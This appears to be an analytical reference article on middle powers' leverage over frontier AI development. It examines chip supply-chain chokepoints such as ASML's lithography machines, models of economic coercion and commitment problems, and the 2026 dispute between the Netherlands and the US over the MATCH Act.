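# When Middle Powers Lose Leverage over Frontier AI

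## Middle powers and what they can bargain over

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is a state or bloc that has substantial economic or industrial weight but hosts no developer of the most capable AI models. The usual examples are the EU and its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and the Gulf states. Companies in the United States build the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The American companies depend on suppliers in middle powers. A Dutch firm makes the machines that print the finest chips, a Taiwanese firm makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory used with them. Middle powers also control large markets, land and electricity for data centres, and votes in international bodies.

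Holdings like these give a government leverage, the ability to change another party's decision by credibly threatening a loss or offering a gain. Each source of leverage, such as control of one input or market, is a lever. How long these levers will last is uncertain. The United States and China are both paying for chip plants at home, and a country that needs an import today may not need it in five years.

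### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a middle power, and writers on AI use the term more narrowly. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht used it for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. *The Race Worth Winning*, a later paper by Leicht and Ball (2026), defines middle powers by capacity rather than wealth. They have strong institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI, the most capable kind. Leicht and Ball distinguish them from the poorest countries, which lack the working economy and bureaucracy that AI could transform, and from the great powers, because middle powers do not control whether and how AI gets built.

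The last clause of Leicht and Ball's definition is awkward because it comes close to settling in advance the disputed question of whether middle powers can affect how AI gets built. By contrast, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI is developed, deployed and governed. This definition depends on ambition, and a country can have the ambition without any means of acting on it.

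*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of regulation published in August 2026, gives the most testable definition of a middle power. It defines one as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models at the point of creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how others deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if, by 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations of computing, a threshold taken from a Californian statute. France and Canada are close to the threshold because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general models, but published estimates put both below it. Britain is a more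 unusual case because Google DeepMind developed in London, but Google bought it in 2014, a sale Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss for the UK.

Schwab and colleagues chose their sample to study regulation. It includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, partly for regional spread and partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty. The Netherlands, which makes machines that every advanced chip plant needs, appears only as part of the EU. A more useful definition for studying bargaining keeps their test about developers and adds a requirement of economic or industrial weight. This brings in the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia and makes Peru a marginal case. India also qualifies, for its market and its industry.

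### Frontier AI, compute, and the difference between training and running a model

"Frontier AI" has no agreed definition either. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects definitions based on capability relative to other models, danger to the public, or the amount of computing used in training, as well as one that dismisses the phrase as hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit define it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, such as writing code and summarising documents, whereas older systems did one. Under this relative definition the frontier moves, so a country that matched last year's best model would still be behind it. A fixed training threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, goes out of date as developers use more computing.

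*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as specialised chips together with the software and infrastructure that run them. Developers use compute in two ways. The first is training, in which they feed a model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal connection strengths, called weights, when it makes mistakes. Training begins with pre-training, which uses the most compute and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Later stages refine the model for particular uses with less compute and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

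Running a finished model, known as inference, takes compute every time someone uses it. Newer "reasoning" models take more because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. To use AI at scale, a country therefore needs both a model it may run and the chips to run it on. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and keep these open-weight models. Others offer access only through an online interface, which the developer or its government can close. In June 2026, an American export-control order temporarily closed access to two of the strongest models of the American developer Anthropic.

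Bengio and colleagues point out that training is also the stage most exposed to hardware controls, because it needs so many chips at once. So people who hope to slow AI development look first at the chip supply.

### From minerals to models

AI accelerators are the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces one from specification to data centre. Chipmaking can take more than a thousand process steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of a single input can stop every later step.

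The chain starts with refined minerals, which China dominates. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how concentrated each step is, Akimitsu (2026) found that the concentration lies more in refineries than in mines. China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths but processes 90 percent. Most cobalt is mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but Chinese plants refine 79 percent of the world's supply. Middle powers, like the United States, are mostly customers at this step.

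Japan's role is at the next step, materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major makers of the silicon wafers on which manufacturers build chips, and Japanese firms also lead in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that carry a chip's pattern. These products cost little compared with the finished chip, but a plant cannot replace one quickly because each must meet extreme purity standards and pass long tests with each customer.

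Engineers design the chip mostly in the United States. Nvidia, the main designer of accelerators, relies on specialised design software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. Arm, in Britain, licenses the processor designs that many chips build on.

Among makers of chipmaking machines, ASML of the Netherlands is the only one that produces extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems, which use light of very short wavelength to print the smallest circuit patterns. Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, lead in much of the other equipment, which is used for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. A chip factory needs all of these types of machine and cannot substitute one for another.

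Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads in fabrication, the making of chips. Samsung in South Korea is the other large maker at the leading edge, and Intel is trying to win outside customers. Total factory capacity is a poor measure of who can make advanced chips, because a plant built for power chips cannot switch to processors or memory. According to the OECD, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together hold nearly 90 percent of the world's wafer capacity.

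An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data moves quickly between them. The South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung make it, as does Micron of the United States. TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, and Japanese firms such as Ibiden supply the base layers. Taiwanese contractors such as Foxconn and Quanta build the servers.

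| Step | Largest share | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Primary gallium | 99% | China |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% | China |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | Japan among the leaders |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% | Netherlands |
| Most advanced processor fabrication | 92% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest of three firms) | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | Taiwan |
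| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | United States |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | United States |

The shares are Akimitsu's, and the softest of them is Taiwan's 92 percent, which goes back to a study from 2021.

Finished servers go into data centres, whose largest operators are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. The chain ends with the models. Akimitsu uses one count, with a looser definition of "frontier" than the one above, in which organisations released 164 frontier models in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and all others 17.

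The middle powers hold the middle of the supply chain. China has the refineries at the bottom, and the United States has chip design, the cloud and the best models. But no holder is independent. TSMC needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and ASML relies on its own network of optical and laser suppliers. This dependence also gives Washington a say over goods the United States does not make. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American export rules reach some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology. A Dutch or Japanese government may therefore have only partial control over whether such a machine is sold or withheld.

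### Influence over development and a share of the results

A government with leverage can ask for influence over AI development or for a share of the results. Influence over development means a say in how fast companies build more capable models, what safety conditions they must meet first, or whether they stop. A share of the results could be guaranteed access to the models, part of the income they generate, or protection by a military that uses them. Public debate often uses the word "sovereignty" for both, but a government may have enough leverage to get a share of the results and far too little to influence development.

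The United Arab Emirates is an example of a middle power bargaining successfully for a share of frontier AI. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant AI data centres. According to Chatham House, it used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to win a place in the American data-centre network and access to advanced models. It still depends on American technology, but on terms it negotiated. Washington had little reason to refuse, since the Emirati investment strengthened America's position. The same kind of deal would not help a government that wanted American developers to slow down, because it worked by giving them more resources to build with.

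The strongest lever middle powers have is the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of very advanced AI, proposes that allies of the United States keep supplying chips in exchange for continued access to America's best models. To make their threat credible, the allies would have to be ready to sell to China instead. American companies would gain customers from such a deal, so Forethought thinks it attainable, though hard. Forethought also proposes that middle powers demand a pause or slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance. It expects that Washington may refuse, because the United States would give up a great deal by pausing if the risk of losing control of AI is low, and because a pause only postpones the problem.

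The same chips could be used to bargain for access or for a halt, but a halt would require the United States to give up much more. Granting access takes little from the United States and earns its companies money. A halt would mean giving up the lead over China that it is racing to keep, so it would take a larger threat to obtain one. This argument rests on reasoning rather than past events, and Forethought admits that threatening to sell to China lies well outside current politics. The argument also allows for a case in which control over chips does affect development. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, treats the concentrated chip supply chain as an asset worth preserving, since new chips from a few sources are easier to track and inspectors would have fewer plants to watch. But that concentration helps enforce a restraint that the leading states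 have already accepted, on their own or because of others, and does not by itself get them to accept one.

The two aims can also conflict. When a middle power hosts data centres or signs contracts in return for access, it adds money and capacity to the development it may want to slow. A government that wants a halt has to be willing to risk its access, and few have said they would.

### The levers, and when they stop being worth using

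Middle powers can bargain over their parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan make lithography and other chipmaking machines, Taiwan fabricates and packages chips, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and others supply wafers, chemicals and some minerals. Middle powers can also bargain over access to a large market and the rules that govern it, above all the EU's. Some can offer sites, electricity and capital for data centres, where the Gulf states are strong, or industrial data, for example from German and Japanese factories. They also have votes in treaty and standards bodies and the option of turning to Chinese suppliers.

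If a country uses any of them, its own firms lose sales and the other side may retaliate. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers could lead Washington to attach conditions to advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts or use security ties as pressure. It argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their place in the chip supply chain as leverage at all, because doing so would invite the confrontation they need to avoid. Leicht and Forethought favor bargaining with it soon. Without giving dates, Leicht expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important, and Forethought thinks middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait, as the United States pulls further ahead.

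For each lever, the question is when it stops being worth using and how a government could tell in advance. Each lever may have two such dates, because a lever that still secures access in 2028 could have lost any power to slow development years earlier.

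## How leverage works and why it expires

A threat to withhold something works under three conditions. The target must stand to lose more from the cut-off than from conceding. The government making the threat must be able to bear the retaliation. And the target must believe the government will follow through. The threat stops working when any of these conditions fails.

Whether a threatened cut-off works depends mostly on how much the target would lose from the cut-off (L), how much it would lose by conceding (C), and how likely it thinks the cut-off is (p). A target that weighs gains against losses concedes when p × L is larger than C. As an invented example, suppose the United States would lose 100 units from a chip cut-off, 10 from granting model access, and 80 from pausing AI development. It would then grant access if it put the chance of a cut-off above 10 percent, but would pause only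 if it put that chance above 80 percent.

The prospect of retaliation lowers p, because a government whose own firms would lose their biggest customer has a strong reason to back down, and the target knows it. Bluffing lowers p further. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states end up fighting. One is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and gains by exaggerating them. Governments therefore discount each other's threats, including sincere ones.

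### Dependence and the authority to cut someone off

The economist Albert Hirschman made the classic case that trade gives states power over each other in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries can both gain from a trade and still depend on it unequally, because one could replace its partner more easily than the other could. A large state can deliberately create this dependence by steering its trade toward small partners. Hirschman advised small countries to avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power.

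*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Most traffic in finance and on the internet passes through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the system that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it and can deny others its use, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in America. The sanctions mattered to those firms largely because of America's place in global finance.

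A government needs the right institutions to get leverage from a hub on its territory. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, is Belgian, but the EU could not weaponize it on its own because its instruments of financial regulation are fragmented and it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. It exercised control over SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously, under American prodding. The EU uses its position effectively in privacy, where its institutions are well developed. A European government that wanted to withhold chipmaking machines would likewise need the legal power to stop the sale and the ability to use that power when its allies object.

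### How large the loss is

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formula. In the model, the target can accept a demand and keep all its inputs, or refuse and lose the ones the coercer controls. The coercer can extract at most the difference between those two outcomes. The coercer can widen that difference by making its own supply more attractive or the alternatives worse, and the target can narrow it by building alternatives in advance.

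When the coercer withdraws its supply, the effective price of the target's foreign inputs rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the coercer's share of the target's imports of an input, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch suppliers when relative prices change. If the coercer supplies 90 percent of the imports and σ is 6, the value Clayton and colleagues use for goods, the bracket is 1/0.1, or 10, and the exponent is 1/5. The fifth root of 10 is 1.58, so the price rises by 58 percent. It rises by 151 percent at a share of 99 percent, and by 38 percent at 80 percent. Switching is much harder in finance, where they set σ at 1.78 and a 90 percent share multiplies the price by about 19.

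Producers lose less than these figures suggest, because they can turn to domestic suppliers and because the input is only part of their spending. For a single sector, the loss of profit (in logarithms) is

β/(1 − β) × Ω × 1/(1 − ς) × ln(1 − m + m(1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1)))

Ω is the share of producers' spending that goes to the sector, and m is the share of that money spent on imports. The elasticity ς measures how readily producers switch between domestic and foreign supply, and β measures returns to scale. Clayton and colleagues set β at 0.8 and ς at half of σ. If a sector takes 10 percent of spending and half of that goes on imports, a coercer that controlled all of the imports could cut producers' profits by about 13 percent. If a rival supplied 10 percent of the imports, the coercer could cut profits by only about 7 percent, so the rival would remove nearly half of the leverage.

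This steep drop is the paper's most useful result for estimating when a lever expires, but it needs adjusting for chips. Clayton and colleagues assume a great power threatening a small economy, whose purchases are too small to move world prices. A middle power threatening the United States faces a buyer large enough to move them. A rival with 10 percent of the market could replace a small buyer's lost supply, but it could not supply American cloud companies unless it also expanded. The estimates also describe the medium run, after firms have rearranged their purchases, and leave out the time it takes to build new plants. The loss in the first years after a cut-off of advanced machines would therefore be larger than the formula gives. σ = 6 is also a value for goods in general. A machine with no close substitute has a far lower elasticity, and the loss grows very quickly as σ falls toward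 1.

The paper also points to a kind of leverage that does not depend on American imports. Clayton and colleagues measure the pressure that an American-led coalition, including the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada, could put on other countries. They estimate that the coalition would lose a great deal of power if its share of finance fell from 90 to 80 percent. By the same logic, an ally that stopped enforcing American chip controls could weaken Washington's power over China by more than the ally's market share would suggest.

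A middle power also has to decide whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares pressure on firms with pressure on governments. A firm is easier to move because it considers only its private cost of complying, which may be far below what compliance is worth to the coercer. A government, however, may influence domestic firms that the coercer cannot reach. An AI company might readily promise foreign customers the same models on the same terms as Americans, but it could not promise that its own government would never order it to cut them off.

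### Why concentration does not measure leverage

Writers on chokepoints often measure them with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which descends from Hirschman's book and is the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and Akimitsu finds several steps in the AI supply chain above 8,000.

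A high score is a reason to look closer, but it does not establish leverage. Two markets that each have one supplier with a 90 percent share and another with 10 percent both score 8,200. If the small supplier could triple its output within a year in the first market but would need five years to build a plant in the second, a cut-off by the large supplier would do far more damage in the second. The index also omits the target's stockpiles, the retaliation the supplier would face, and whether any government can order the supplier to stop selling.

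Akimitsu scores the market for frontier models at about 500 when developers are counted separately and above 5,000 when they are grouped by country. The country score is more relevant to bargaining between states, because a government can cut off access to all the firms under its jurisdiction at once.

An input's share of a chip's cost is also a poor guide to leverage. If an input makes up 1 percent of the cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only 1 percent. Akimitsu concludes that suppliers of such inputs threaten buyers through lost supply rather than higher prices. A government that controls one gains little by taxing it. Its ability to stop delivery gives it leverage only until the buyer has another source.

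### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) explained why agreements between multinational companies and their host countries tend to decay. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the host can raise taxes or demand more. Local firms may learn enough to replace the company, and the government may eventually expropriate it, as many governments did to foreign companies in the early 1970s.

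Building a chip plant, somewhat like building a mine, shifts bargaining power to the host country. A middle power's manufacturer can negotiate over subsidies and other terms before it builds in the United States, but afterwards the plant is on American soil and under American law. When a middle power is the host, as with foreign data centres, the shift favours the middle power.

Vernon's model has been much less accurate outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, found that where technology keeps changing, the company loses bargaining power very slowly and may even gain it. The host stays dependent because it wants the next product as well as the current one. Eden and colleagues describe a study of Mexico in which the government's bargaining position was strongest before foreign carmakers entered, when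 they wanted access to its market. The carmakers' position improved after they had built ties with local suppliers and customers.

This evidence suggests that a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that keeps bringing out better machines can hold its position for a long time. But the host governments in these studies were mostly in developing countries with little prospect of making the technology themselves, whereas the United States already has several leading makers of chip equipment and can pay for more. The evidence is less encouraging for countries that host data centres, because a government that seized a building full of AI chips would get no new chips or models from the company.

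### Promises that the stronger side cannot make

A long-term deal may fail to protect a middle power whose leverage is going to weaken. Under such a deal, the middle power would keep supplying, and the leading state would promise access or restraint for decades. Fearon's other main reason why states fight is that a state that expects to become stronger cannot bind its later self, and the other side knows that the stronger state will have no reason to keep its word. Matthew Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at Glance, 2013) describes a rising and a declining state that would both prefer a guarantee to a war. The declining state may attack anyway, because the guarantee will be worthless once the other side dominates.

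Suppose that using its lever today would bring a middle power benefits worth 20. The leading state offers benefits worth 5 a year for six years, or 30 in all, and both governments prefer that deal. But if the lever will stop working in two years, the leading state can stop providing benefits then. The middle power can count on only 10, so it does better to use the lever now. If the lever lasted five years, the middle power could count on 25 and would accept the deal.

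*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that large and rapid shifts in power cause this breakdown in several kinds of conflict. One is bargaining over something that affects future bargaining power, and Powell's example is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Chipmaking machines and data-centre sites also affect future bargaining power. A middle power that trades them for promises helps the other side become strong enough to break those promises later. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and considers commitment problems an especially important source of the risk of pre-emptive war.

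Debs and Monteiro, whose work Kocher discusses, dispute this argument. They hold that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war, because if everyone can see a build-up, the threatened state can deter it by warning that it will attack. War becomes possible when states are unsure whether a build-up is happening, as with Iraq in 2003. Outsiders can see a new chip plant being built, but they have much more trouble judging how far a company's AI research has advanced. A middle power may therefore act on a false alarm, or discover too late that it has lost its leverage.

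Because of the commitment problem, a middle power has reason to use its leverage early, while its threat still works, and to seek permanent guarantees that do not rest on goodwill. A copy of a model's weights, running on chips in the middle power's own territory, is much harder to take back than online access, although it becomes outdated as newer models appear. A guarantee could also take the form of shares in a company, or a treaty that the leading state would find hard to break because many other countries have signed it. Forethought's proposed exchange of chips for access would need a guarantee like these to outlast the supplier's leverage.

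But using leverage can also make it expire sooner. Farrell and Newman note that America's 2018 decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its suppliers appears to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant supplier can gain by limiting its freedom to coerce, because customers who feel safe do not build alternatives. Whether restraint would help a middle power depends on why the target is building alternatives. If Washington subsidises chip plants mainly because it fears a war over Taiwan or wants the jobs, a Dutch promise never to cut off supplies would do little to slow that effort.

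### What a one-year halt would deny

A cut-off stops new deliveries, but the chips that the target has already installed keep working. How much a halt hurts therefore depends on how fast the stock is growing. The following calculation is this reference's own illustration. Let installed compute grow by a factor g each year, and let s be the share of new supply that the target can replace from other sources. A country that starts the year with 1 unit would normally end it with g units. Under a halt it ends with 1 + s(g − 1). The missing share is

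(1 − s)(1 − 1/g)

The result also depends on time to bite, which is how long a threat takes to hurt its target once a government carries it out. If existing orders can supply chip buyers for the first fraction t of the year, the missing share falls to (1 − s)(1 − g^(t − 1)).

| Yearly growth factor g | Share of new supply replaceable, s | Compute denied if the halt bites at once | Compute denied if it bites after six months |
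|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 47% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 20% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 33% | 18% |

A halt in chip supplies sets AI companies back most when they are buying chips fastest, because most of the compute that a country will have next year then does not exist yet. If growth slows from a factor of 3 to 1.5 a year, the same halt denies half as large a share of next year's compute.

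The loss looks smaller when measured in time. With g = 3 and nothing replaceable, a one-year halt leaves the target exactly one year behind its earlier path. If the target can replace 30 percent of new supply, it falls about seven months behind, and at 70 percent, less than three months. A government therefore cannot secure a long pause in AI development by threatening a one-year halt, unless the target greatly fears losing ground to a rival during that year. Otherwise, the threat would have to be open-ended, and the government would have to bear open-ended retaliation. The calculation treats all compute as equally useful and ignores chip wear and withheld deliveries that arrive once the halt ends.

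Time to bite also has to be shorter than substitution time, the time the target needs to replace what it has lost. If a cut-off takes two years to hurt and the target needs five to replace the input, the target suffers for three years, but if it can find a replacement in eighteen months, it never suffers. Chipmaking machines keep working after the supplier stops selling new ones, so a ban on machine sales works slowly unless the supplier also withdraws spare parts and servicing. A ban on finished chips works sooner.

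### Three ways a window closes

The window, the period in which using a lever can still gain more than it loses, most often closes through **substitution**. The target builds its own supply or finds another supplier, and L falls. In Clayton and colleagues' formula the drop is steep, so much of the leverage can disappear while the supplier still has 80 or 90 percent of the market. A government that starts to worry only when its share falls below half will have waited too long. Leverage over a buyer as large as the United States should decline more slowly, because the new source must have enough capacity to supply it.

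The leading state may also cross a **capability threshold**, a level of AI capability beyond which it no longer needs what the middle power offers. AI systems might do so much of the engineering that designing a replacement takes months instead of years, or the leading state might already have enough compute to keep its lead without further deliveries. Neither would remove the need to build factories, so nobody can say with confidence where such a threshold lies or whether one exists for a given input. The prospect of a threshold matters even before anyone reaches it. As being first comes to look more valuable, C rises for any demand to slow down but may hardly change for a demand for foreign access. The middle power would then lose influence over development before it loses influence over access.

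A middle power can also lose leverage through **dependence**, even if the lever itself doesn't change. Once its companies, hospitals and ministries run on American models, retaliation becomes too damaging to risk. A ban on exports of chipmaking machines might take a year or more to hurt American AI companies, whereas closing remote access to a model hurts its users the same day. Deals that exchange chips or sites for model access speed up this loss of leverage, because each new user who relies on the models increases the harm Washington can threaten by cutting off access.

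## Lithography machines, chip fabrication, memory and packaging

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends heavily on which step of chipmaking it stops. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, American AI developers might not notice for a year or more, but no other supplier could replace the machines. If Taiwan withheld finished chips, they would notice within weeks, though the United States is already paying for plants that could one day replace part of that supply.

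Most of these steps are extremely concentrated. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, where a monopoly scores 10,000, Akimitsu puts lithography for the most advanced chips at 10,000, advanced packaging at 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory at 4,174, using 2025 market data. Akimitsu gives no score for fabrication, only Taiwan's 92 percent share. The packaging score probably overstates how hard it would be to replace TSMC, because it leaves out competing methods such as Intel's. It is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share of CoWoS, TSMC's name for its method of mounting processors and memory side by side.

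### ASML's machines

An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine produces light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML, which makes the machines, buys the optics from Zeiss in Germany. Each machine costs around $250 million. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, notes that copying the laser alone would mean finding and assembling 457,329 parts. Nikon and Canon of Japan both spent heavily on rival machines and gave up.

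Withholding new machines is a slow threat because a machine that ASML doesn't deliver this year would have gone into a factory that opens later. Factories already running would lose nothing. If chipmakers' stock of machines grew by a hypothetical 20 percent a year, a one-year halt in deliveries would leave them with 17 percent less printing capacity than they had planned, by the stock-and-flow formula in the previous section. The same formula gave a 67 percent loss for a halt in chips, with compute tripling each year.

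Withdrawing servicing would take effect faster than halting deliveries because chipmakers' existing machines need spare parts and regular maintenance by the supplier's engineers. If a servicing ban were added to the halt in deliveries and idled a quarter of the existing machines within a year, the loss in the example would rise from 17 to 38 percent. It is hard for anyone outside ASML and its customers to know how many machines would stop, and how soon.

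The Netherlands would also have trouble directing either threat at the United States. American customers accounted for only about 16 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, compared with 27 percent from China, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis of transatlantic export controls. Most of the machines that print chips for American AI companies are in Taiwan. To hurt those companies quickly, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from servicing TSMC's machines, which would hurt Taiwan first.

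As chipmakers open plants in Arizona and Texas, Taiwan's leverage weakens, but the Netherlands keeps its leverage because the new plants need the same Dutch lithography machines. Relocation also makes it easier for the Netherlands to target restrictions at the United States.

### The American hold on ASML

Negele and colleagues treat a European refusal to supply TSMC as an extreme scenario and do not recommend it. They argue that it would be hard to carry out because ASML relies on American technology, above all on Cymer, its American division, which makes light sources for its machines. Europe also depends on the United States for military security, cloud services and energy, so each side could badly hurt the other, which they call a kind of mutual deterrence.

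Washington's main legal instrument is the **foreign direct product rule**. American export law normally covers goods that leave the United States or contain enough American content. The rule extends it to goods that foreign companies make abroad, if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or are made with equipment derived from it. Most advanced chipmaking equipment contains American chips or is made with American tools, so most of it falls under the rule wherever it is made.

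The US Commerce Department names the goods and the destinations, and a foreign company then needs an American licence to ship them there. If ASML or Tokyo Electron ignored such a rule, the United States could cut them off from American technology, fine them and seize assets, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Washington has also offered exemptions to allies that adopt equivalent controls, so it can get the controls it wants without enforcing the rule against them.

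Negele and colleagues say that denying machines or maintenance to TSMC would risk violating the rule. This seems doubtful because the rule, as they describe it, restricts shipments and does not require anyone to ship. But the penalty would work whether or not ASML had broken the rule. The United States can deny ASML American parts for selling to China, and it could find grounds to do the same if ASML stopped supplying Intel. Without light sources, ASML could not build machines for anyone, although the United States would then get no new machines either.

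Export control is also mainly a national power in the EU. The Dutch government decides on exports of ASML's machines, and Germany would decide on exports of Zeiss's optics. Negele and colleagues see this as an obstacle to fast joint action. It also means The Hague could act without the agreement of the 26 other EU countries, but it would then face the retaliation largely alone.

### The MATCH Act

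A dispute under way in December 2026 shows how these limits work. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill, concerns machines that ASML and Japanese firms sell to China. According to an April announcement from the office of one of its sponsors (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026), the bill would ban selling and servicing the most important equipment anywhere in China and cut off all facilities run by five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Allies would have 150 days to show progress toward matching the American controls. After that, the Commerce Department would impose them through the foreign direct product rule.

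Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* described a later draft of the MATCH Act that dropped some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected. The draft kept a countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines, which print with deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water and are the best that ASML may still sell to China in any number. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The MATCH Act's supporters in Congress hope to pass it as part of the yearly defence bill, due for debate in December. If it became law by the end of the year, the 150 days would run out around the end of May 2027.

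The Dutch government has publicly objected to the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but also that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten criticised the bill beside the French president in Paris, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, and in early December announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

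So far this is lobbying. Stopping deliveries to American chipmakers, or the servicing of their machines, would be a far larger step, and the Netherlands would be taking it to protect sales to China, a cause few of its allies would want to support. The scaled-back draft suggests that objections have had some effect, though American companies were objecting too.

The bill could also undermine the bargaining strategy that Forethought proposes, in which allies gain leverage by being ready to sell to China instead. If Washington can block Dutch sales to China by rule, the Netherlands can't credibly threaten to make them. Its only leverage would then be refusing to supply the United States and its partners, which is the option that would bring the worst retaliation.

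### Who could replace ASML

China is trying to build its own lithography machines at two levels, the easier of which is deep-ultraviolet immersion. In July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass production. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to deliver them to leading Chinese chipmakers. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Potkin's source said the Chinese machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase similarly said that producing a handful of machines is different from having a tool that can run reliably over thousands of wafers.

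Extreme-ultraviolet machines are much harder to build. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it, partly with components from second-hand machines. It generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, and its weakest point was the optics, which ASML gets from Zeiss. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

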